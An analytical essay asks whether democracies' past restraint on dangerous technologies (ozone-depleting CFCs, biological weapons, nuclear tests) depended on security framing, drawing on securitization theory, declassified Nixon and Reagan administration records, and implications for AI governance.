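# Did past restraint on dangerous technologies depend on security framing? Ozone, weapons bans and the case of AI

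## The question, the cases and the terms

Restraint on a dangerous technology means a binding or effective limit on making, testing, using or releasing it. Democracies have accepted such limits several times and defended them in quite different terms. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans, and they presented the treaty as protection of human health and the environment. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which forbids its parties to test nuclear weapons anywhere but underground, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 are usually classed as arms control, a branch of security policy.

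The contrast raises the question of whether a democracy must see a danger as a security threat before it will limit a technology early, or whether other arguments can also persuade it to act. The answer matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because people who fear a catastrophe, such as the loss of human control over very capable systems, have to decide how to put their case to governments.

### Framing and securitization

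Framing an issue means presenting it as a particular kind of problem, which suggests who should deal with it and how. For example, radioactive fallout can be framed as a health problem for physicians and food inspectors, or as a by-product of strategic rivalry for defence ministries to handle. An environmental or health framing presents a danger as harm to people or nature, and suggests dealing with it through ordinary regulation, scientific advice and treaties. A security framing presents the danger as a threat to survival that takes priority over other concerns and justifies exceptional measures.

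The standard theory of security framing comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of scholars around the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, and its main statement is *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. They studied "securitization", the process by which an audience comes to accept a security framing. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) sets out the steps. A speaker, usually someone with authority such as a minister, declares that something threatens the existence of a "referent object", which the speaker claims has a right to survive. The referent object is often the state, but it can also be an industry, a national identity, an ecosystem or a single species. The speaker asks for emergency measures outside the normal rules. An audience, which may be the general public or a political or military elite, then accepts or rejects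 the claim. If the audience rejects it, the speaker has made only a "securitizing move", and E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* describes the securitization as having failed.

This account builds on the philosopher John Austin's idea of a speech act, an utterance that does something as well as describing something. A person who says "I do" at a wedding marries by saying it. *Securitization and Desecuritization* (Wæver, 1995) argues that an official who calls a development a security problem likewise claims a special right to block it by whatever means are necessary. The theory deliberately leaves aside whether the danger is real. Traffic accidents kill far more people each year than terrorist attacks, as Critical Legal Thinking points out, yet governments have treated terrorism as the security issue since 2001 and have suspended civil rights on that basis.

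An issue may lie outside public debate, or it may be "politicized", which means that governments make decisions and spend money on it under the usual procedures while opponents contest what they do. Securitization takes the issue out of this ordinary politics. Some scholars add a category between the two. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) uses a scheme with three categories. Threat-based securitization names a direct danger to survival and justifies secrecy and unconstrained action. Risk-based securitization names conditions that could lead to harm and justifies precautions and safety margins. Normal politics trades one good off against another.

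A treaty that cuts the use of a chemical because it might do grave harm looks much like the middle category, risk-based securitization. If that category counts as security framing, then so does almost every precaution, and the claim that restraint needs security framing becomes true nearly by definition. The claim is testable only if security framing is defined narrowly, as presenting something as a threat to survival that takes priority over other concerns and justifies exceptional measures.

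Even the narrow sense is awkward to apply to a treaty. The review article *‘Securitization’ revisited* identifies the audience as a prominent weak spot in the theory. The founders wrote little about it, and they required a claim to "gain enough resonance" to make emergency measures legitimate without saying how to measure resonance. Different audiences may also disagree. The article cites the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003, for which Tony Blair had the formal agreement of Parliament but not the moral support of public opinion. For a treaty, the audience with formal power is whoever ratifies it, which in the United States means two-thirds of the senators voting.

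Floyd, in *Security and the Environment*, drops the audience test. On her account, a securitization exists when the relevant agent changes its behaviour and justifies the change by pointing to the declared threat. Her test is easier to apply to historical records, since speeches and policies survive better than states of mind. She also does not require rule-breaking. On a strict reading of the 1998 theory, even the weapons bans might not count as securitizations, however often their supporters spoke of survival, because a government that signs a treaty and sends it to the legislature in the regular way has broken no rules. To learn what persuaded democracies, we should look at whether advocates framed the danger as one of survival and whether the people who decided acted on that argument, even if the full process in the Copenhagen sense was not completed.

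### The nation or humanity

Security framings also differ in their referent object, the group whose survival is said to be at stake. A national security framing presents a threat to the nation, usually from a rival state. George W. Bush used one when he persuaded a majority of Americans that Saddam Hussein held a stock of usable weapons of mass destruction. A humanity security framing presents the technology or hazard itself as a threat to humankind. Atomic scientists have used one since 1947 in the Doomsday Clock, which shows how close they judge the world to be to catastrophe and treats nuclear weapons as a danger to everyone, whoever owns them. Although both examples concern weapons of mass destruction, Bush's framing called for disarming an enemy, while the scientists' framing calls on every owner, including their own government, to accept limits.

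Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritization and security constellations*, extended the theory to this larger scale. Securitization research had concentrated on the middle level of world politics, where states and similar groups define one another as friends or enemies. Buzan and Wæver added "macrosecuritization", securitization with a referent object larger than a state, such as a civilization or humankind. According to Vuori, in *Chinese Macrosecuritization* (2024), they proposed four candidates: the Cold War, the campaign against nuclear weapons, climate change and the "Global War on Terror". Macrosecuritization is therefore wider than humanity security framing. In the Cold War, each camp claimed to defend a universal way of life against the other, so the threat was still an enemy. The hazard itself is the danger only in the framings that Vuori classes as physical threats to humanity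 or the planet, such as nuclear war and climate change.

A humanity security framing may not carry much force. Vuori notes that national security has a place in legislation, so declaring a national emergency tends to give officials new powers, whereas an international declaration of climate emergency mostly expresses how serious the problem is. A state can often meet a national threat alone or with allies, while a threat to humanity tends to require cooperation among rivals and sometimes a surrender of sovereignty. Vuori also judges that climate change was for a long time a matter of global politics but not of global security, because the measures stayed ordinary even as the language grew apocalyptic.

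Wæver had gone further in 1995, arguing that the concept of security refers to the state and that no tradition of thought about security exists in non-state terms. He added that calling environmental damage a security problem evokes threat and defence and gives the state a leading role, which "is not always an improvement". Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, similarly question the political scientist Nathan Sears's assumption that the logic of security stays the same when humanity takes the place of the nation. They suspect that using the word "security" would bring in the habits of national security. Sears (2020), in *Existential Security*, saw part of this danger himself and warned that a national security frame could make threats to humanity worse. In practice the national and humanity-wide framings often appear together, as Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity’s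 failure to establish existential security*, observes of nuclear politics, so a speech that mentions survival has to be read closely to tell which framing it uses.

### Early restraint and the main cases

A precautionary success is restraint that governments or scientists adopted before the main harm occurred or before anyone had proved it, and that then held and reduced the danger. Restraint can therefore be early relative to the harm, the proof or both. Where harm builds up slowly, as with skin cancers from a thinning ozone layer, a government could wait for firm proof and still act before most of the damage. It could also act on weak evidence after the damage had begun.

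The remaining parts of the definition require restraint to hold and to reduce a danger. The Soviet Union failed the first requirement by running a large secret biological weapons programme after it had joined the treaty that forbids one. The second is hard to establish when the feared harm never comes. The first rules on recombinant DNA (the splicing of genes from one organism into another) were early in both senses, but if the experiments were safe all along, the rules averted little. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the opposite difficulty, because the harm came long before the ban. Armies had used poison gas on a vast scale in the First World War, so a ban in 1993 can count as precautionary only with respect to later wars.

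Six cases carry most of the argument.

| Case | Date | Measure | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy control | 1946 | The Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of dangerous nuclear activities; the United Nations never put it into effect | International security |
| Test ban | 1963 | Partial Test Ban Treaty: no nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water | Arms control |
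| Biological weapons | 1972 | Biological Weapons Convention: no development, production or stockpiling | Disarmament |
| Recombinant DNA | 1974–1976 | A voluntary pause by scientists, the Asilomar conference, then guidelines from the US National Institutes of Health | Laboratory safety and public health |
| Ozone | 1987 | Montreal Protocol: binding cuts in CFCs, which later amendments turned into a phase-out | Environment and health |
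| Chemical weapons | 1993 | Chemical Weapons Convention: no development, production, stockpiling or use, with inspections | Disarmament |

The dates show when states signed or first proposed each measure, except for recombinant DNA, where they cover the steps from the pause to the guidelines. The list includes the Baruch Plan because it failed. Successes alone could not show whether security framing made a difference, because they would not show how often the same framing failed.

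The last column records how officials and textbooks classify each measure, not which argument persuaded people to adopt it. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde listed five sectors in which people make security claims: military, political, economic, societal and environmental. An environmental treaty could therefore in principle rest on a security argument, and a legislator may vote for an arms control treaty because fallout harms children's bones.

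### Three meanings of "needed"

The claim that security framing was needed can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others. Here, *S* stands for a security framing of the danger and *R* for restraint.

The claim of necessity is that restraint would not have happened without a security framing. One clear case of restraint without that framing would refute it as a general law. Its defenders can narrow it, for instance to weapons, and then the ozone treaty no longer counts against it. They can also limit it to a single event, such as the 1963 treaty. Other treaties are then irrelevant, and the argument depends on what would have happened if that treaty's advocates had spoken differently.

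The sufficiency claim is that *S* reliably brings *R*. Few people would defend this openly, but campaigners who treat winning the security label as the whole task come close to assuming it. The Baruch Plan and Floyd's study of American policy under Bill Clinton both count against it. Floyd found that officials presented environmental damage as a threat to national security but that their practice did not match their rhetoric. She concludes that the administration, not the American people, benefited.

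The remaining claim is about probability. It holds that restraint is more likely with a security framing than without one when everything else is equal:

P(*R* | *S*) > P(*R* | not *S*)

Smoking is related to lung cancer in this way. Many smokers never develop the disease and some non-smokers do, but smoking greatly raises the chance. No single case can prove or refute a claim of this kind. The condition "everything else equal" is also hard to meet, because the gravest dangers tend to prompt both talk of survival and efforts at restraint.

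Securitization theory does not support the two stronger claims. Vuori, drawing on Wæver, argues that securitization is neither necessary nor sufficient for achieving security as a policy. Governments can take security measures without declaring a threat, and a declaration that everyone accepts can still lead to a policy that fails. His argument is about security policy in general, not limits on technology, so it does not settle the historical cases. It does suggest how security framing could make restraint more likely without being required for it. Vuori notes that a government may lose trust and popular support if it acts without a public justification, and an accepted security claim reduces that risk.

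### Four views

There are four competing views. The first, which is close to Sears's work, is that governments will restrain a catastrophic danger in time only if they treat it as a security threat. The second is that environmental and health arguments can be enough, and its evidence is ozone and recombinant DNA. The third, more material view is that outcomes depended on the costs of restraint, the supply of substitutes and the means of verification (checking that others comply), and much less on framing. The fourth is that security framing works against restraint because it encourages rivalry, secrecy and a rush to get ahead; in the notation above, it reverses the inequality. The founders of securitization theory leaned towards this fourth view. According to Floyd, they generally regarded securitization as bad, though they granted that it could win attention for environmental problems.

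Some of these views are compatible on some points. Someone who thinks costs and substitutes settled the ozone case may still think a security argument decided a close vote on a weapons treaty. Someone who thinks national security framing fuels arms races may still want governments to treat a technology as a threat to humanity. Sears's warning about national security framing is close to that position.

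## The view that a catastrophic danger must be treated as a security threat

Democracies elect governments for a few years at a time, and a catastrophe that is unlikely in any one year seldom becomes urgent within a single term. Suppose that a technology carries a 1 per cent chance of disaster each year. The chance of disaster is then about 4 per cent over a four-year term and about 63 per cent over a century:

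1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.04

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The view that governments must treat a catastrophic danger as a security threat starts from a weakness of ordinary politics. A leader who ignores the danger will probably leave office before anything happens. Each successor can ignore it for the same reason, and sooner or later the catastrophe will probably happen under one of them.

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), which builds on Sears's work, traces the weakness through the history of the atomic bomb. A summary of the article, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, cites surveys in which many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war had a sizeable chance of killing them, yet most of them did not name it among their country's biggest problems. Howard Schuman and his colleagues gave two reasons in 1986: people thought they could do nothing about nuclear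 war, and they placed it in the distant future, while unemployment and inflation were already hurting them. Voters today also enjoy the benefits of a dangerous technology, while much of the risk falls on people who are not yet born.

When a technology is new, people disagree about whether it threatens anyone. By the time they agree, industries and armed forces depend on it, and removing it is expensive. The summary calls this the Collingridge dilemma and argues that it arose with nuclear weapons in the 1940s, when President Harry Truman was only half persuaded of the danger and Stalin seems never to have considered international control.

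Supporters of a security framing expect it to correct these faults. A claim about survival can make even an improbable danger a top priority, so that presidents and prime ministers handle it themselves and can justify large costs. The claim also comes with a proposed way out, which may counter the feeling that nothing can be done. In *Nathan Sears*, Belfield (2023) wrote that securitization may be "even necessary" to motivate action and international cooperation. He also called it a dangerous move, because governments could use it to justify illegitimate or counterproductive policies.

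American spending on biodefence, or defence against attacks with germs, gives this argument some support. The government spent tens of billions of dollars on it after anthrax attacks killed five people in the United States in 2001. E-International Relations' *The Threat of Biological Weapons* defends the decision to treat such attacks as a threat to survival. It disputes the reasoning of a critic, Klotz, who multiplied the probability of a biological attack by the deaths it would cause and did the same for pandemics and everyday infectious diseases. Klotz concluded that biodefence received more money than this comparison justified. The essay replies that attacks do harm beyond the deaths they cause and that attackers look for gaps in any defence. It adds that the worst case is very bad. The World Health Organization estimated that 50 kilograms of anthrax bacteria, released upwind of 500,000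 people, would kill 95,000 of them.

The security framing apparently did get an improbable danger more attention than its probability alone would have. However, the government was also reacting to an attack that had just happened, and the essay defends the spending as a way to improve detection, hospitals and medicines. Such protection demands much less of a government than limiting its own technology.

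### Sears's theory of failure

Sears asked why governments so often fail to act even after someone has warned of a catastrophic danger. He had defined such dangers in a 2020 article as threats that originate in human action and could cause anything from the collapse of civilization to human extinction. He found two existing frameworks inadequate for them, national security, which protects states, and "human security", which protects individual people. He developed a full theory in his doctoral dissertation, defended at the University of Toronto in October 2022, according to Lecavalier and Stiles (2023). He died in a fire in Montreal the following March, before he could turn the dissertation into a book.

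According to the theory, no world authority can declare an emergency on behalf of humankind and act on it, so the decision falls to the great powers. Sears proposed identifying these powers by their capacity to destroy humanity, and Belfield reports that Sears listed the United States, Russia and China.

Within each great power, a humanity security framing of a danger competes with a national security framing. Under the humanity framing, the remedy is for all the great powers to accept limits, while under the national framing, it is to become stronger than the rival. A government can seldom pursue both fully, because a limit that protects humankind may also limit the nation's power.

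If the humanity framing prevails, the great powers may be able to agree, which makes extraordinary action possible. But each power puts its own strength first if the national framing prevails, and fear of the other side outweighs fear of the shared danger. The usual result is what Sears calls "macrosecuritization failure", in which states do too little to reduce the danger even though someone with a legitimate claim to speak has declared it a threat to humanity and offered a way out.

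Three conditions decide which framing prevails. The first is how stable the distribution of power among states is. When a rival is catching up, one side or the other will see a treaty that freezes present positions as a trap. The second is the power and interests of the people within a country who make security claims to its government. For instance, scientists may urge restraint while a military service defends its programme. The third is what political leaders believe about the threat. Sears applied the theory in detail to atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, biological weapons from 1968 to 1972 and AI since 2014, as part of a set of ten cases.

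The theory explains why alarm so often produces an arms programme instead of a limit, which the general argument does not. However, Sears defines failure partly by the outcome, since a case counts as a failure only if the danger remains. Effective restraint is therefore not independent proof that the humanity framing worked. A fair test would first establish which framing prevailed, using what leaders told one another while they were deciding, and only then look at the result.

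In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) studied nuclear weapons and climate change and concluded that policymakers in a world organized around states tend to "eternalize" global threats to survival. If the state system itself produces that habit, better framing, such as a more persuasive appeal to humanity, may change little.

Sears's theory alone does not establish that restraint needs a security framing either. He set out to explain when great powers take extraordinary action. The stronger conclusion also requires that ordinary regulation and treaty-making be too weak for a catastrophic danger. That may be true of only some dangers, depending on how many countries must stop, how much they would give up and how quickly they must act.

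### The national version

Lewis-Jones shares Sears's concern for the survival of humanity but argues that measures to protect it will succeed only if states present them as serving their own national security. A nuclear war that ended civilization would end the state too, so in principle the interests of humanity and the state coincide. Other writers put the national interest first and expect everyone else's safety to follow from it.

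The best-known argument of this kind about AI is *Situational Awareness* (2024), a long essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He thought it plausible that by about 2027 AI systems would be able to do the work of an AI researcher. Companies could then run many copies of such a system, which could speed up AI research until they produced superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He argued that the first country to have it would gain a decisive military advantage, even over a rival with nuclear weapons.

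On this view, the most urgent danger is that an adversary develops the technology first or steals it. Aschenbrenner wrote that he worried most about China or another adversary stealing the trained system just before research accelerated sharply. He thought AI companies' defences against spies were far too weak, and he did not think a private firm should control a technology of such military importance. He expected the American government to take charge through a national effort he called "the Project".

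Aschenbrenner also took seriously the danger that people might lose control of superintelligence. He believed that researchers could solve this problem but would need time, and that how much they had would depend on how far ahead the United States was. A lead of one or two years would let the country spend an extra six months on safety research at the most dangerous moment, which a lead of one or two months would not allow. He therefore regarded secrecy and fast progress as safety measures, and he dismissed a pause in development. In summing up, he urged readers to treat superintelligence as a national security question, keep the United States in front and avoid botching the work.

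The argument does address the short-sightedness of ordinary politics, since defence ministries already plan for improbable disasters and spend heavily on weapons that they hope never to use. A government can also act on a security threat without waiting for its rivals to agree, whereas an appeal to humanity usually depends on their agreement. The essay gives less support to restraint, because it does not propose a limit on building the most capable systems. It calls for tight control over who can obtain them and expresses hope that the leader in the race will slow down briefly near the end. Critics doubt that a government in the middle of a race would give up any of its lead for the sake of caution.

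### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

The best historical case for this view is President Richard Nixon's decision in November 1969 to give up biological weapons. The United States had run a biological weapons programme since 1942. Nixon ended its offensive part without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same, and in 1972 both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The case fits the view because security officials ran the process and a head of government made the decision.

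The process began with concern about public opinion. Critics were attacking American chemical and biological weapons because of the Vietnam War, and the death of thousands of sheep near an army test site in Utah in 1968 had added to the anger. Wampler (2001) published the declassified documents in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird expected the criticism to grow, so on 30 April 1969 he asked for an immediate study by the National Security Council, where the president meets his main advisers on defence and foreign policy. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, agreed and ordered the study on 28 May. It was to examine the threat from other countries, the usefulness of the weapons and whether to ratify the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which forbids the use of chemical and biological weapons in war.

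The summaries in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* show that the Defense Department was late with its contribution to the review and that Kissinger moved the deadline to October. At the end of that month a review group discussed the draft for 90 minutes and asked for seven changes, including a clearer distinction between offensive and defensive research. The final report, about fifty pages long, set out several options: to keep lethal biological weapons, only incapacitating agents, or only research.

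By the time Nixon met the council on 18 November, the two main departments had nearly agreed on biological weapons. The day before, a State Department official had sent the Secretary of State a memorandum advising him to support Laird, who wanted to limit the biological programme to research for defence and protection against technological surprise. According to the State Department's summary, the council spent most of the meeting on chemical weapons and also discussed how tear gas and herbicides fitted with the Geneva Protocol.

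Scientists had made much of the case for giving up the weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had been Kissinger's colleague there, sent him studies arguing that biological weapons carried high risks and had limited use in the American arsenal. A panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee recommended that the United States renounce all offensive biological warfare, stop buying materials for it and destroy its stocks. In October Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, pressed these recommendations on Kissinger. He also gave a political reason, writing that wide publicity for the decision would counter the "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity" that earlier policy had created.

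One argument is that biological weapons have little military value. A biological agent takes days to make soldiers ill, so it cannot stop an attack already under way. Wind and weather make its spread hard to predict, and a contagious agent may reach the attacker's own people. A country with nuclear weapons also has another means of retaliation.

Concern about proliferation, the spread of weapons to new owners, led to the same conclusion. Biological weapons could kill on a mass scale at a small fraction of the cost of nuclear weapons. Meselson argued that if American laboratories perfected them, the work would mainly benefit countries that could not afford a nuclear arsenal. This gave the United States a selfish reason to want a universal ban.

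*National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) records Nixon's decision that the United States would renounce all biological warfare, including the use of agents that only incapacitate. Research would continue for defensive purposes such as immunization, and could cover "offensive aspects" where that knowledge was needed to plan a defence. Laird was to propose how to dispose of the existing stocks, and the United States would support the principles of a draft treaty that Britain had presented in August. The memorandum kept chemical weapons for deterrence and retaliation, and it exempted tear gas and herbicides, which American forces were using in Vietnam.

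### The convention and the Soviet violation

The British draft led to the Biological Weapons Convention. The same bacteria can be used to make a vaccine or a weapon, so the treaty's limits depend on purpose. It forbids microbes and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. A laboratory may therefore keep a small amount of anthrax for medical research but may not put it in bombs.

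The treaty did not provide for inspectors to check compliance. Nixon's government could accept this gap more easily because it had already decided that it did not need the weapons, whatever the Soviet Union did. Nixon sent the treaty to the Senate on 10 August 1972 and said that it would "enhance the security of the United States and the world community" (quoted in Byron 2012, *The Biological Weapons Convention*). The Senate gave its consent in December 1974, and the treaty came into force in 1975.

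The Soviet Union also signed the convention, then greatly expanded its programme in secret. Belfield describes it as the largest biological weapons programme ever and the only one with a capacity close to that of nuclear weapons. He questions whether Sears should have counted the convention as a success. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk and caused what Wampler calls the deadliest accident in any Cold War biological warfare programme. Defectors later confirmed the programme's scale.

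The United States did not fully comply either. The Central Intelligence Agency breached Nixon's order by keeping a small stock of biological agents, including 100 grams of anthrax, which a Senate inquiry exposed in 1975. Wampler thinks such revelations probably helped to motivate the Soviet programme, because Soviet officials suspected that the Americans had never stopped. This can be at most part of the explanation, since the Soviet expansion had begun by about 1973, before the inquiry. The American exception for research into offensive aspects may have made Soviet officials suspicious earlier.

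Restraint mostly held in the United States but failed in the Soviet Union. The American renunciation comes close to a precautionary success, since Nixon acted before anyone had used modern biological weapons on a catastrophic scale, but the treaty as a whole does not, because the Soviet Union broke it. In 2001 the George W. Bush administration rejected a proposed protocol on monitoring and compliance. The administration's stated reasons included doubts that the treaty could be verified and worries about defensive research and confidential business information.

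### Survival or military interest

In his public statement of 25 November 1969, Nixon cited the danger to humankind. In the copy held by the Meselson Archive, he warned that biological weapons "may produce global epidemics and impair the health of future generations", and he introduced his decision in the next sentence with "therefore". He also said, in announcing the decision, that mankind already held too many of the seeds of its own destruction. These passages come close to a humanity security framing, but they also include a health argument.

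The internal documents focus more on security. According to the State Department, when Kissinger briefed Nixon for the council meeting, he stressed the need for policies compatible with national security and arms control objectives. The study weighed options by what the weapons could do and what other countries had. Domestic politics also mattered. Wampler recounts that the day after the announcement, Nixon had Kissinger brief the White House staff to make the point that Lyndon Johnson, Nixon's predecessor, could not have achieved this. Neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentioned the decision in his memoirs, which would be strange if they had thought of it as a step to save humanity.

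Nixon may have treated chemical weapons differently from biological ones because only biological weapons can start an epidemic, which would support the survival argument. Officials also saw more military use in chemical weapons, as a deterrent against other countries that had them. Both reasons favoured the same choice, so the comparison cannot show which one decided it.

Toxins offer a better test. These are poisons that living organisms produce, such as the one that causes botulism, and after the November announcement officials disagreed about whether they counted as biological or chemical weapons. A toxin does not reproduce or pass from one person to another, so it cannot cause a global epidemic. The American stock included 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin and a few hundred pounds of an incapacitating agent, and the military chiefs thought only the latter worth further research and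 development. In February 1970 Nixon gave up toxins too. Low military value would explain that decision, but fear of epidemics would not. Nixon may also have wanted to avoid embarrassment, which is also unrelated to survival, because keeping poisons made from bacteria would have made his earlier promise look insincere.

Sears's three conditions fit the case fairly well. The nuclear balance was relatively stable, the scientists had allies inside the government, and Nixon came to regard the weapons as expendable. Yet this last belief could have led him to give them up without any contest between a national and a humanity framing. A president who thought biological weapons vital to the nation's survival would be unlikely to have renounced them unilaterally.

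Defenders of the view can reply that the question reached the president because it concerned weapons, and that the argument about proliferation was an argument about security. Both points are fair if security means whatever defence officials deal with, but they count for less under the narrow definition, which requires a claim about survival. Officials in 1969 mostly compared options in a routine policy review and recommended giving up weapons that they judged of little use. The case shows that a security establishment can give up a weapon it does not much want, but it gives far less reason to think that talk of survival would persuade the same officials to give up one they valued.

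## The view that environmental and health arguments can be enough: ozone and recombinant DNA

Nixon's officials saw little use for the weapon they gave up, but CFCs were useful to almost everyone. They do not burn, poison people or corrode metal, and by the mid-1970s manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators, propel hairspray, blow plastic foam and clean electronic parts. Governments still limited them, and argued over the limits mainly in terms of health, the environment and money. Ozone is the leading example for people who think such arguments can be enough. A smaller one is the restraint that biologists placed on their own experiments with recombinant DNA between 1974 and 1976.

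### From spray cans to the Vienna Convention

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Chlorine destroys ozone without being used up. A single atom can destroy more than 100,000 ozone molecules, according to *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, a brief from the International Institute for Sustainable Development. Ozone absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light, so a thinner layer would mean more skin cancer and cataracts, as well as damage to crops and sea life, but nobody had yet observed the ozone loss or these harms from it.

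Molina later recalled that he and Rowland took the issue to policymakers and the news media because they saw no other way to make society act. They also called for a boycott of aerosol products containing CFCs, according to *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* by Andersen, Rockström and colleagues. The chairman of DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, called their theory "a science fiction tale". Shoppers worried about skin cancer could switch deodorants without waiting for a government to act, and many people did so before the first bans, according to Works in Progress' *How we fixed the ozone layer* (2021).

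In 1977 Congress added a section on ozone to the Clean Air Act. It required the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere, if the effect might endanger public health or welfare. This health statute let the EPA act as a precaution, without proving harm. Benedick (1987), the chief American negotiator on ozone, enclosed a State Department memorandum with his briefing *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* that describes the threshold as low compared with those in other environmental laws. In 1978 the EPA banned CFCs in most aerosols. Canada, Norway, Sweden and a few other countries took similar measures.

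The bans still did not cover refrigerators, foams or solvents. Andersen and colleagues report that worldwide emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals were roughly stable from 1975 to 1984, because producers made up for lost aerosol sales by promoting new uses, such as cleaning electronic parts. The political effort also weakened. Anne Gorsuch, Ronald Reagan's first EPA administrator, dismissed ozone depletion as another environmental scare. Yet in March 1982 the National Academy of Sciences still predicted an eventual loss of 5 to 9 per cent of the ozone, according to a chronology from the New Jersey Institute of Technology.

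Talks on a treaty had begun that January under the United Nations Environment Programme. *Ozone Diplomacy, Ozone Regime Negotiations, and the Arctic* (Özçelik, 2021) describes three camps. The Toronto Group, which included the United States, Canada and the Nordic countries, wanted cuts in the use of CFCs. The European Community preferred a freeze on production and asked for more research, while developing countries wanted money and technology if they were to do without the chemicals. All three camps could accept the Vienna Convention of 22 March 1985. It committed governments to protect "human health and the environment" from changes in the ozone layer and to share research, but set no limit on any chemical.

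Two months later, three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. The discovery caused intense fear of sunlight and illness, but not of an enemy. Newspapers printed warnings about skin cancer, rumours spread of sheep going blind, and some readers worried about the researchers working at the South Pole.

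### The argument inside the Reagan administration

By 1986 American officials had a legal reason to want a treaty. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued the EPA under the Clean Air Act, and a court order required the agency to publish a proposed decision on further regulation in 1987. If the talks failed, the United States might have to restrict its own industry while foreign competitors carried on. Vuori observes that national security has a place in legislation and so gives officials power to act. The same is true of public health, and in this case a health law was pushing a reluctant government towards an international agreement.

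In a November 1986 memorandum seeking authority to negotiate, the State Department described risks to health and ecosystems that were significant even if scientists could not yet quantify them well. It proposed a freeze, then reductions that might reach 95 per cent, to provide a "margin of safety" while research continued. This language fits Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's middle category, risk-based securitization, rather than security framing in the narrow sense.

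Elsewhere in the administration, Interior Secretary Donald Hodel led a group that doubted the science and opposed deep cuts. National Security Archive (2024) quotes a memorandum in which Paul Gigot, a White House Fellow, warned that the administration might find itself "allied with Germany's Green Party". An environmental framing could evidently put off conservatives who disliked environmentalists.

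The White House's own economists helped to change the argument. Papers for a cabinet-level meeting, held in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *05/20/1987 (2:00pm) Domestic Policy Council Meeting re Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), include a memorandum from the Council of Economic Advisers, which drew on the EPA's risk assessment for the number of American skin cancer deaths that a treaty would prevent among people then alive and those born up to 2075:

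| Step in the draft treaty | Deaths avoided in the United States |
|---|---|
| Freeze and a 20 per cent cut | about 992,900 |
| A further 30 per cent cut | about 78,700 |

The economists put a money value on these lives and concluded that the benefits of the first step exceeded its costs by about 100 to 1. They added that people would pay a good deal to go outdoors without elaborate protection from the sun. In *Domestic Policy Council with the President Stratospheric Ozone*, talking points for a meeting with Reagan in June, the Council of Economic Advisers (1987) admitted that it had been sceptical at first because environmentalists had too often cried wolf. An appeal to survival might well have sounded to these economists like another false alarm, but they trusted a comparison of costs and benefits, which is normal politics.

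The figures supported the first step much more strongly than the second, which accounted for only about 7 per cent of the deaths avoided. Yet the second step caused the sharpest dispute. In the Domestic Policy Council's June 1987 memorandum to Reagan, only the EPA and the State Department supported a further 30 per cent cut that would take effect automatically unless two-thirds of the parties voted to stop it. Six agencies wanted the parties to vote for the cut first, and three did not want to schedule it at all. Reagan initialled the EPA and State Department's option.

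Reagan's reasons for doing so are uncertain. On 18 June he wrote in his diary, "Right now I don't have the answers", and within a week he had approved every position the State Department had recommended. Benedick later gave most of the credit to Secretary of State George Shultz. In a letter to the attorney general, Shultz had written that many people considered ozone the highest environmental priority on the global agenda. He also warned of lost international credibility, a political backlash at home and American regulation without a treaty. The Senate had voted 80 to 2 for a prompt cut of at least 50 per cent. According to Time, Shultz told documentary makers that Reagan's surgery for skin cancer and love of riding outdoors may have helped him see what was at stake. These possible reasons concern health, diplomacy and domestic politics, and none of them depends on declaring an emergency.

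On 25 June the White House (1987) issued instructions that placed the treaty among the administration's efforts "to adopt sound environmental policies" and justified the freeze by its health and environmental benefits. On 16 September delegates in Montreal adopted a protocol close to those instructions. It froze consumption of five CFCs and then cut it in stages to half the 1986 level. It also froze consumption of three halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers, and gave developing countries ten more years to comply.

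### Security language before and after September 1987

National security appears in the American papers mostly as a reason for weaker controls. The working group that prepared the May meeting reported support for freezing halons without reducing them, "given its defense uses". In June the Defense Department backed the 20 per cent cut for every CFC except CFC-113, which had military applications and no available substitute. Reagan rejected that exception, but halons were frozen rather than cut.

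Officials spoke of a "threat" to the ozone layer, but they asked for no exceptional powers and did not claim that the danger overrode other concerns. Shultz wrote of a growing consensus on the threat, and after the signing the State Department told its embassies that the agreement addressed a serious threat to "a vital global resource". A strict reader might see a referent object here, meaning something valuable that is said to be in danger. However, officials weighed the danger against costs and designed a treaty whose limits the parties could revise after each scientific review.

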